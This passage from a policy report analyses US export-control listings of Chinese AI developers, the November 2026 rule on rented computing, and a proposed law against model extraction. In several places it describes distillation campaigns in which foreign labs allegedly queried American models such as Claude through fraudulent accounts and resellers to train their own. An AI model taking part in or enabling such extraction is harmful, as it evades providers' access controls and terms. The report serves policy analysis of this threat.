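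The chips are a more conventional ground for listing Moonshot than the copying. Its alleged acquisition of servers supports a listing better than renting them in Thailand does, because China-based companies need a license for chips that advanced, while renting was lawful under BIS's older advice, at least until the rule of November 2026. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said more definitely, in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the servers in Thailand. BIS listed Megaspeed for a risk of diversion alone, so a confirmed purchase of GB300 servers should be more than enough.

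Listing MiniMax would test whether copying alone is sufficient grounds, because the two papers contain no other specific allegation against it. BIS would have to defend a disputed theory of harm with evidence largely from the company's competitors. A court would probably let the listing stand, but allies might well ask whether one of their own companies could be listed next.

One advantage of listing a company for copying alone is that the company knows how to get off the list. Just Security recommends that Washington offer clear terms, such as a verifiable commitment to stop the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. MiniMax could get off the list by meeting those terms. But if BIS also listed DeepSeek for supporting the military, DeepSeek would remain listed after it stopped copying, so it would have less to gain from stopping and might not do so. BIS could lessen the problem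 by stating each ground separately in the notice and explaining how the committee would treat a company that had resolved one of them.

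## What has listing done to the companies already on the list?

The threat of a listing can deter a laboratory only if listing hurts. Economists who compared listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones found that the listed companies usually lose sales and cut jobs, although those that researchers can track mostly stay solvent. Very few companies have changed their conduct to get off the list.

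### Sales, jobs and assets

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated how listing affects a company's financial results. All three work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They used financial records for 2012 to 2024 from a commercial database, which had enough data for 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list. They compared how each company's results changed after listing with how similar unlisted companies' results changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as a slowdown in the Chinese economy.

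Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 percent lower than the comparison predicted, total assets were 36 percent lower and employment was 33 percent lower. The revenue shortfall grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five, though only companies listed before 2020 have five years of results. Listed companies ran down their cash and cut jobs more slowly than their sales fell. Their ability to meet their debts did not change significantly.

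Sales fall this much even though a listing restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the products may get worse without American parts, that customers may see the company as a risk, or that it may be unable to fill its orders. They cannot tell from their data which matters most.

The solvency result partly reflects the choice of sample. The sample included only companies with at least three years of data after listing, so a company that closed within two years would not appear. The data also did not show whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate. If it had, some of the revenue it appeared to lose was recorded under the affiliate. The average company had about 640 employees before its listing, so the results are weak evidence about much larger companies such as Huawei.

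Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found a much smaller effect among manufacturing and information technology companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen. In the year companies were added to the Entity List, their total assets fell by about 6 percent relative to matched unlisted companies, and even this result was not significant under a second estimation method. The studies differ so much partly because Hayakawa and Yang mainly measured the first year. They also counted every traded company in a corporate group as listed, even if BIS had named only one member, which would dilute any effect.

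They also found that government subsidies to the listed companies rose by about 23 percent. The extra money went mainly to companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial, while companies under case-by-case review built up their inventories. Zhipu and the other model developers in the January 2025 notice are in the stricter group, so the Chinese government would probably subsidize developers listed on similar terms.

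### The cost to American suppliers

A listing also hurts the companies that sell to the listed party. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines the share prices of 156 American companies that sold to Chinese targets, using data from 2010 to 2022. In the 20 days after BIS listed a customer, the supplier's shares fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier.

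The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent compared with similar companies that also exported to China. Banks lent them less and charged them more. In the three years after the restriction, they did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones.

Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with these customers than they otherwise would have, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers may have feared that goods would be passed on to a listed company, or that BIS would list more of their customers. A listing can therefore restrict trade well beyond the companies it names, even without the Affiliates Rule.

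The study's total loss of $130 billion calls for caution because it is the average loss multiplied by the number of suppliers, and it measures what investors expected at the time, not sales the companies later lost. The data also combine the Entity List with the Military End-User List and the milder Unverified List, and those two lists supplied more than 40 percent of the Chinese names. The share-price result barely changed when Crosignani and colleagues left out the Unverified List.

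Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found a similar loss of 2.93 percent for American suppliers, while shares in Chinese suppliers of the same listed companies rose by 3.48 percent. Investors evidently expected orders to move from American companies to Chinese ones, and data on supplier relationships suggest they were right. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

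Suppliers outside the United States also gained, especially those in allied countries. For years, the Dutch company ASML sold Chinese companies chip-printing machines that they could not get from American suppliers, until the Dutch government restricted the sales too.

### Research spending and patents

Economists disagree about whether listing makes Chinese companies more innovative. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found an increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang found no change. The World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found a decline in patents.

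| Study | Chinese companies studied | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers | Research spending relative to company size up 16.58 percent the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies traded on mainland exchanges, 2017 to 2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Traded manufacturing and IT companies, 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending |
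| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies among about 28,000 that file patents | Patent applications down 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality |

Hayakawa and Yang explain part of the disagreement. Earlier studies often divided research spending by a company's total assets, a ratio that rises when assets shrink even if spending stays the same. But a 6 percent fall in assets would raise the ratio by only about 6 percent, so this cannot account for all of a 16.58 percent increase. They also object that BIS tends to list productive, heavily subsidized companies, which might have increased their research anyway. Hu and colleagues did not adjust for this.

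Cao and colleagues measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors before their listing. Other listed companies filed at least as many patents as before. Companies that already had many patents also lost less. Listing therefore seems to harm research most when it breaks up a partnership, and it may have little effect on a laboratory without American collaborators.

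Patents are a poor measure of an AI developer's progress because its main product is a model. Liu and Wen (2025) studied 168 listed Chinese AI companies in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?* Those with stronger ties to Chinese universities did more research in new directions, and those that relied on Western patents did less. The study compared listed companies with one another, so it does not show what listing caused.

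### Huawei and the argument about substitution

Huawei is the usual example of a company that survived its listing and became less dependent on American technology. After BIS listed it in 2019, Google could no longer provide its services on Huawei's phones, so Huawei developed its own operating system. Its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, then lost access to the most advanced factories abroad. Huawei's revenue fell sharply but later recovered as it built phones and AI processors around its own chips.

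Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the company was listed in 2019. Hayakawa and Yang report that it rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, which is about 12 percent a year. It had grown by about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, so the later increase is weak evidence that listing backfires.

*Why China Succeeds* (2026) argues that American restrictions speed up Chinese substitution because they kept foreign competitors out of the Chinese market and gave domestic products time to mature. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a related adjustment among AI developers. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules, and made its training more efficient. But DeepSeek was adapting to chip controls that covered the whole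 country, not to a listing.

The best statistical evidence that losing supplies can stimulate research also comes from a rule other than the Entity List. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted certain goods with military uses. It compares Chinese importers of the restricted goods with importers of similar goods that the rule narrowly excluded. The importers of restricted goods increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. This design is stronger than comparing listed and unlisted companies, because BIS did not choose the importers by name. However, companies on the Entity List usually lose access to everything subject to the EAR, which is much harder to replace.

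Cao and colleagues studied whole fields of technology and found mixed effects on patenting. It rose modestly in Chinese fields that supply the sanctioned ones, which is consistent with companies developing substitutes, but fell in fields that use the sanctioned technology.

Substitution also takes money and time. Huawei was already spending more than 100 billion yuan a year on research when BIS listed it. Zhipu, by comparison, raised about $410 million in its last funding round before BIS listed it.

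### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu is the closest precedent for listing a model developer. It told customers in January 2025 that the listing would have no "substantial impact" on its business, according to Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025). Investors had valued the company at close to $3 billion the year before.

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in early 2026. Its shares jumped in June after Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable and Mythos, because investors expected foreign customers to turn to Chinese models. They were trading at about HK$1,461, up 33 percent on the day, according to NDTV's *This AI Firm's Stock Jumped 33% After US Government Restricts Access*. Zhipu was also planning to sell 9.1 to 38.8 million new shares in Shanghai, or 2 to 8 percent of its capital. Those figures imply about 446 million existing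 shares, worth roughly $83 billion at that price. That is nearly 30 times the valuation before the listing, although it is based on the share price on one unusually good day.

The Entity List did not prevent any of this, because it does not prohibit investment in the companies on it. Two American banks were recommending the shares. JPMorgan preferred Zhipu to its rival MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, and cut MiniMax's rating to neutral.

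Zhipu also kept releasing models. It published GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026 and GLM-5.4 on November 23. People familiar with the matter gave Reuters two explanations for the delay to its larger flagship, GLM-5.5: American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the November chip rule could push the release into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters via The Business Times). Neither explanation involves the listing. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

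Moonshot has never been listed, but it expects even longer delays if it loses its overseas computing. It relies more on rented foreign data centers, which the November rule restricts, and a person with knowledge of its operations said that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. An AI developer's exposure to American pressure seems to depend much more on where it gets its computing power than on whether it is on the Entity List.

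Zhipu had been adjusting its supply before November. When it was listed, general chip controls already kept it from buying Nvidia's best processors, so the listing took away relatively little. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant whom Lin interviewed, said Zhipu has worked with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's Ascend chips. He also said that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Zhipu will have less reason to care about American licenses.

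The listing did not stop Zhipu from raising money, finding customers or building competitive models. Zhipu might have grown faster without it, but one company's record is not enough to tell.

### Business that moves elsewhere

Inspur kept operating through its subsidiaries and Sugon's business continued through Nettrix until BIS listed those companies too in March 2025. TechRepublic judged that Inspur and Nettrix had largely avoided significant operational setbacks from the earlier restrictions.

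These cases seem to conflict with the finding that American suppliers drop even unlisted Chinese customers. But that finding is an average, and a supplier may accept more risk for a customer as large as Inspur. If a listed company can move its contracts to an affiliate, the size of the penalty depends on how quickly BIS lists the affiliate too.

Koren and Spicher, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that a list that stops growing loses value as a control. Procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so an unchanged list covers fewer of the companies that matter. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to change the entry in 2022 and 2024 because the company kept changing its name.

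Koren and Spicher made the argument in June 2026, eight months into the pause in additions. The November listing of Megaspeed and its associates ended the pause, but seven names in about 13 months is still far below the earlier rate. The older entries still had some force during the pause. Six of BIS's seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June arose from Entity List violations.

### Does listing change conduct?

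Albertson and colleagues describe removals from the list as rare and often the result of clerical errors. Sandvine is one of the few companies removed because it reformed. BIS listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used the company's technology to censor news and target activists. Sandvine withdrew from dozens of countries and strengthened its oversight of human rights risks, and BIS removed it from the list that October.

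Sandvine had good reasons to comply. It was a Canadian company with American investors and depended on Western customers and suppliers. It could also easily separate the conduct BIS objected to from the rest of its business by leaving Egypt and selling elsewhere. A Chinese laboratory listed for helping the Chinese military cannot leave China, though one listed only for copying could stop copying.

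ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shows what stronger pressure can do. BIS listed it in March 2016 over a scheme to send American goods to Iran, but almost immediately gave its suppliers a temporary license to keep selling to it. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017, agreed to a large penalty, and was removed from the list. But in April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and imposed a denial order that cut off all American supply.

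ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within weeks it said its main operations had stopped. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed the case directly. BIS lifted the denial order in July 2018 after ZTE paid another $1 billion, replaced its leadership and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the American government. The order did far more than the listing to force those changes, because the temporary license had kept American goods flowing to ZTE while it was on the list.

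A Chinese AI developer in 2026 doesn't depend on American suppliers as ZTE did, and it probably lacks the government support for a settlement that ZTE had. American chip controls have already removed most of the supply that a listing would threaten, so a listed developer would gain little by getting off the list. It might again be able to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but only with BIS approval. The Chinese government accepted American monitors inside ZTE because it wanted to save the company. If it now answers listings with subsidies, as Hayakawa and Yang found, a developer has less need to satisfy the US government.

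## What would a listing do to an AI developer and to the users of its models?

If BIS listed a Chinese AI developer in December 2026, the listing would add little to the controls on advanced chips, because those already apply to every company headquartered in China. It would do more to cut off American software, technical support and ordinary hardware. Americans could still lawfully run the developer's published models, though some companies would probably stop using them.

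### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For years, Chinese developers rented chips abroad that they could not buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this access with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is already binding, though BIS is collecting comments until January 19, 2027. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

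A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data center if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each number it multiplies. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of 15,832.

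The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up across the chips that the Chinese customers can use. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive more than twice the threshold each year without a license.

Suppose a German data center has 2,500 H100s and rents 600 of them to Moonshot, giving it about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting it 200 more would raise the total to about 12.7 million, which is above the threshold. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer, so the German company needs a license even if the chips were in its building before the rule took effect. It must also count chips at its other sites if they share computing work over a network.

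BIS says that a 2023 control already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing. If the German center had only 1,000 H100s, Moonshot's 600 would be 60 percent of the total. On BIS's reading, supplying those chips would have required a license even though Moonshot was well below the new threshold. BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. The National Law Review objects that BIS's reading makes the ban retroactive, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

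BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case and allows no license exceptions. The rule also applies when a customer from another country uses the computing to train models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license.

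The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but the exemption does not cover the limit on rented computing. An American company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but still need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of the center's computing power to Moonshot.

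A Chinese company could still rent chips installed in the United States, because the rule as written covers only exports. A developer could also split its work among unconnected data centers to stay below the threshold at each, though this is a poor way to train a large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

Law firms also describe what counts toward the limit differently. WilmerHale refers to the access that Chinese companies receive at a data center, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing provided to one company. If BIS adds customers together, two Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit.

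### Moonshot's release schedule

One person told Reuters that, without overseas computing, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, according to the report in The Business Times. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

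One anonymous person described this internal estimate, which assumes a complete cutoff that the rule does not impose. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where a data center can still buy advanced chips without a license if it keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold. The company also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Part of the slowdown comes from American companies' defenses against distillation, which had already delayed Moonshot's work, according to a second person who spoke to Reuters. That person said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

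Alibaba may be less exposed. It designs its own chips and is relying on them to limit the long-term damage, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

Suppliers and customers reacted to the rule quickly. BIS had not listed Moonshot, but The Information reported in November that the company had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The timing suggests that the rule was the reason in both cases.

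### What a listing would add

The table assumes that BIS adds a developer headquartered in China to the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no Footnote 4 designation.

| Input | Is it already restricted? | What a listing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips shipped to China | Yes. BIS presumptively denies licenses for the most powerful chips and reviews chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case | Nothing for the most powerful chips. The presumption of denial would also cover the H200 |
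| Servers in third countries | Yes, if they contain advanced chips, because the controls follow the company's headquarters | Little for AI servers. The developer would also need a license for ordinary American servers and networking equipment. An unlisted foreign subsidiary could still buy them while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |
| Rented computing | Yes, above 12 million TPP or half of a foreign data center's computing. Smaller rentals and data centers in the United States remain open | Nothing directly, on BIS's older advice about cloud services |
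| Less advanced chips | Mostly not | American chips would need a license, which BIS would presumptively deny. Many foreign-made chips would remain available without Footnote 4 |
| Software tools | Mostly not | Private copies, updates and technical support would need a license. Published software would remain available |
| American models | Providers' own terms restrict access, but no general export control does | Unsettled for access through an API. Published weights would remain available |

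For the H200, a listed developer would lose only its chance at a conditional license. Case-by-case review covers only chips below 21,000 TPP with limited memory speed, according to the notice in the Federal Register. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, at 36,000 TPP, does not. BIS also attached nine certifications, by the National Law Review's count, including a cap tied to shipments within the United States.

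A listing would change more for software. An American vendor can sell an ordinary programming tool to most Chinese companies without a license, but it would need a license to send the listed developer the tool or an update, or to explain unpublished technology to the developer on a support call.

BIS's older advice on cloud services also covers software on an American server if the customer cannot download it and receives no code or license key, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A listed developer might therefore keep using the hosted version of a tool after losing the installed one.

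For large-scale computing, the November rule achieves most of what a listing's supporters want, and it applies to every Chinese developer at once. It also binds the data center operators, whom BIS could otherwise reach only by listing them or writing to them individually. But the rule treats developers the same whether or not they copied American models, so it gives none of them a reason to stop copying, whereas a listing would single out a company for its conduct.

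A listing might also work through the rule, because BIS would probably be less willing to license a data center to serve Moonshot if Moonshot were on the list. BIS could decide that a listed company is the end user of any chips that a data center dedicates to it, much as it now reads the 2023 control. The listing would then apply below the threshold too. Congress could give BIS firmer authority for this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

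### American products built on Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are already part of well-known American products. In November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak summarized. Airbnb said it had built Alibaba's models into its customer support. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot. The delivery company DoorDash reported that it had authorized and deployed several families of Chinese models. The chairmen warned of security risks, but their report did not establish that these companies' use of the models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

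The three companies are not unusual. The National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenRouter's figure is a rough guide to American use at best, because its customers come from many countries and can easily switch to a cheaper model.

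Tom's Hardware warned in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* that listing DeepSeek would also affect the American companies and users who rely on it. It probably would, but few of the effects would come from a legal ban on using the models.

### What users could still do, and what would become risky

If BIS listed Moonshot, Anysphere could keep the Moonshot model it already has, download later versions if Moonshot published them, adapt them and sell the result, because none of this involves sending anything to Moonshot. Anysphere could also pay Moonshot a license fee, which only blocking sanctions would prevent.

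The risk begins when a user of the model sends something back to the listed company. If an Anysphere engineer found a fault in the model, she could post a fix online for anyone to use, because published software is outside the EAR. But Anysphere would need a license to email Moonshot the same fix with some of its own unpublished code. Hiring Moonshot to adapt a model to Cursor would raise the same problem, because Moonshot's engineers would probably need to see unpublished code.

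Anysphere could also need a license to send its own version of the model back to Moonshot, even though Moonshot made the original. Anysphere started from published weights, but if it trained them further in the United States and kept the result private, the new weights are not published. They would then require a license if weights count as software or technology under the EAR.

Customer data usually falls outside the EAR because most of it is not software and does not explain how to develop, produce or use an item. Other laws may still restrict it. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits some transactions that would give China access to Americans' bulk sensitive personal data and restricts others, whether or not the recipient is on the Entity List.

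Alston & Bird's *DeepSeek Grabs Headlines, But Could It Be Unlawful by April* predicts that American companies will argue that using DeepSeek's service is not a sale of data. It suggests that they document their reasoning, given the penalties. A company can avoid most of this risk by running the published model on its own servers. If Airbnb runs Alibaba's models this way, its guests' messages need not reach Alibaba.

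### What cloud hosts would have to check

An American cloud company could still offer a listed developer's published model to its customers, but it would have to watch what it sends to the developer. Usage logs can contain customers' source code, for example. Unpublished work on making the model run faster can count as "technology" under US export rules, so the company would need to stop its engineers from sharing it privately with the developer's engineers.

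A host faces more difficulty when the listed developer is its customer. According to BIS's older advice, the host can rent the developer computing power but must not let it download software that is subject to the EAR. The host also has to recognize the developer, which may buy through a reseller.

A listing is stricter about knowledge than the November rule, which applies only if a supplier or operator has "knowledge", including awareness of a high probability. A host that unknowingly sent software to a listed developer would still have broken the rules, and BIS would consider its ignorance only when setting the penalty, as Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) explains.

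Data centers outside the United States already need a system for screening customers because of the November rule. Chip suppliers must obtain information about a center's customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the center refuses or cannot provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

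Katten advises operators to go further by asking customers whether they will train models, contractually forbidding resale to Chinese companies, and keeping a running total of the computing that each group of related customers uses. It also advises lenders to check for export control problems before they finance a data center.

After a listing, these operators would have a few more names to screen for. The extra cost would be greater for an American software company that has never shipped a chip and has no screening system. The cost would rise further if BIS let the Affiliates Rule return in January 2027, because exporters would again have to trace who owns their customers.

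### Is a listing worth the cost?

The best argument for listing a developer is that it would warn suppliers. After earlier listings, American suppliers also dropped many unlisted Chinese customers. Listing Moonshot would therefore probably make chip dealers and data centers more wary of other Chinese developers, even in deals that BIS would never have discovered.

*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a complaint about a similar effect from Ma Jihua, an industry analyst. He said that companies could face restrictions simply for being part of a particular supply chain, and that it was becoming harder to tell which business was allowed. His complaint is reasonable, and it suggests that a listing can deter more trade than it forbids.

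Listing may deter the developers themselves less than it would have before November. A company already losing its overseas computing has less to lose from a listing, and it would not regain that computing by ending its copying. Washington might have had more leverage over Moonshot if it had threatened to restrict rented computing only for developers that copied American models. But that would have left other Chinese companies free to rent large numbers of advanced chips, which the rule aimed to prevent.

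The main harm from a listing would be over-compliance, where companies give up more than the law requires. A company lawyer who sees Alibaba's name on a government list may tell engineers to remove Qwen from a product, even though running it is lawful. Small companies are the most likely to do this because they cannot easily pay for advice on whether sending Alibaba a bug report counts as an export.

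Users who switched would lose a cheap model that they can run on their own machines. Garbarino and Moolenaar want Chinese models out of federal systems, but their report concluded that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. American closed models are at least as capable as the Chinese ones. According to the National Law Review, government evaluators put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in May 2026, and in July they judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

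GLM-5.2 is also evidence that over-compliance has limits. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 17 months when it published the model under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, and the government's own evaluators later tested it. Listing Alibaba would be a much harder test of those limits, because many American products now depend on its models, while few depended on Zhipu's when BIS listed that company.

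Researchers could still test a listed developer's published models, build on them and publish the results. They would have to stop sharing unpublished code privately with its engineers, and some universities would probably end whole projects to be safe. The developer might also stop publishing its weights if foreign companies no longer wanted to work with it, though Zhipu kept publishing its weights after it was listed. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that bills to control cloud access and AI systems would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. A listing should do less damage to American research than those bills because it applies to particular companies.

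BIS could reduce over-compliance by stating in the listing notice that Americans need no license to run or adapt the developer's published models. This would not weaken the listing, because the law already permits that use. It might make the developer look less dangerous to American users, but BIS's warning is meant for suppliers.

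## What would Congress add, and what other penalties exist?

The End-User Review Committee can probably list a company for copying AI models under existing rules, so a new law would matter mainly if it made officials use that power or gave them a stronger one. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would order the government to name foreign companies that copy American models, require a listing vote on some of them, and let the president freeze their US property. As of early December 2026, neither the House nor the Senate was known to have passed it.

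### What the bill calls an attack

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on April 15, 2026. As introduced, the bill protects only "closed-source" models that belong to Americans. A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private, sets the terms of use, and gives access through an API or another interface that it controls.

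A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorized extraction of such a model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of three things:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

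The definition is broad in some ways. For example, the word "improve" covers data cleaning and grading, and there is no minimum scale. Under this definition, a student in Beijing who borrows an account and has Claude correct ten training examples for a class project would have committed a model extraction attack. CNAS limited its own definition to extraction "at scale" so that it would not cover minor violations.

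In other ways the definition is narrow. It refers to "such querying" without having mentioned querying before. On a literal reading, it covers only people who put questions to a model, so it would not cover someone who broke into Anthropic's servers and copied Claude's weights. Yet the bill's opening statement lists weights among the things attackers take, and Huizenga described the bill in similar terms, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, could argue that it made no queries. The definition also excludes a laboratory that distills a Chinese model whose maker had distilled Claude, because the Chinese model has no American owner.

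Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose of the querying from all the circumstances, including the volume, pattern and timing of the requests; their concentration on particular abilities; the use of coordinated accounts; and a match with the development schedule of another model. Anthropic published this kind of evidence about MiniMax in February. The rule would make purpose easier to prove, because an American developer can see the questions but usually not what the laboratory did with the answers.

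It could also mislead. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. That traffic would be large and coordinated even if nobody trained a model on it.

### Who counts as an "entity of concern"

A foreign person or company is an "entity of concern" if it is located or headquartered in a country of concern, has its ultimate parent there, or operates under the direction or control of such a company. It also qualifies, wherever it is based, if it is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack.

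The countries of concern are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, and any other country under a US arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates. The third route does not require a link to any of these countries, so a doctoral student in Toronto who trains a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would qualify. The bill covers only foreign persons, so it would not apply to an American company that did the same.

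The bill treats resellers separately, as "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern barred by the model owner's location rules. The bill exempts services that merely disguise a user's location so that people in China can read the open internet.

The rules for resellers depend on where they are. According to CNAS, resellers of access to American models are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. A Hong Kong reseller is an entity of concern because of its location. An independent reseller in Singapore probably isn't, because it sells access without extracting anything itself. The first assessment would not have to name it, and it would not face the bill's blocking sanctions. It could still come up for a listing vote, because the clause on later assessments covers all such resellers.

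### The assessment and the public list

Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department would have to determine which entities of concern had conducted attacks or run account networks. It would work with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which handles export licensing. The department would also have to identify any foreign government agencies that gave material assistance, estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years, and assess the economic and security damage. The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress 30 days later and update them every year for three years.

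Some of this would be difficult. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which falls well short of showing that a particular ministry helped.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* predicts that the assessment will show how much each laboratory depends on distillation, and describes this finding as particularly important. Public evidence doesn't yet show this. The bill calls for the assessment to cover the consequences of successful attacks but doesn't expressly mention how much they contributed to a laboratory's models, so officials could leave that out.

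The State Department would publish the names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The list would include companies that had conducted or directed an attack "in the past year", and a company could stay on it for up to five years. Resellers would not appear unless they had directed an attack. The list would carry no penalty of its own, and the bill provides no procedure for a company to contest its inclusion.

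The one-year limit would exclude some well-known accusations. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the assessment would be due on June 30, 2027. By then, the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would be too old to be grounds for putting anyone on the list.

### A vote that skips the companies already accused

Section 5(a) requires the End-User Review Committee to decide by majority vote, within 210 days of enactment, whether to list certain parties. The vote covers only parties that attacked, or helped attackers, "after the date of the completion of the assessment", as identified in the routine assessments that follow the first one. Most descriptions of the bill instead assume that the vote covers the parties named in the first assessment.

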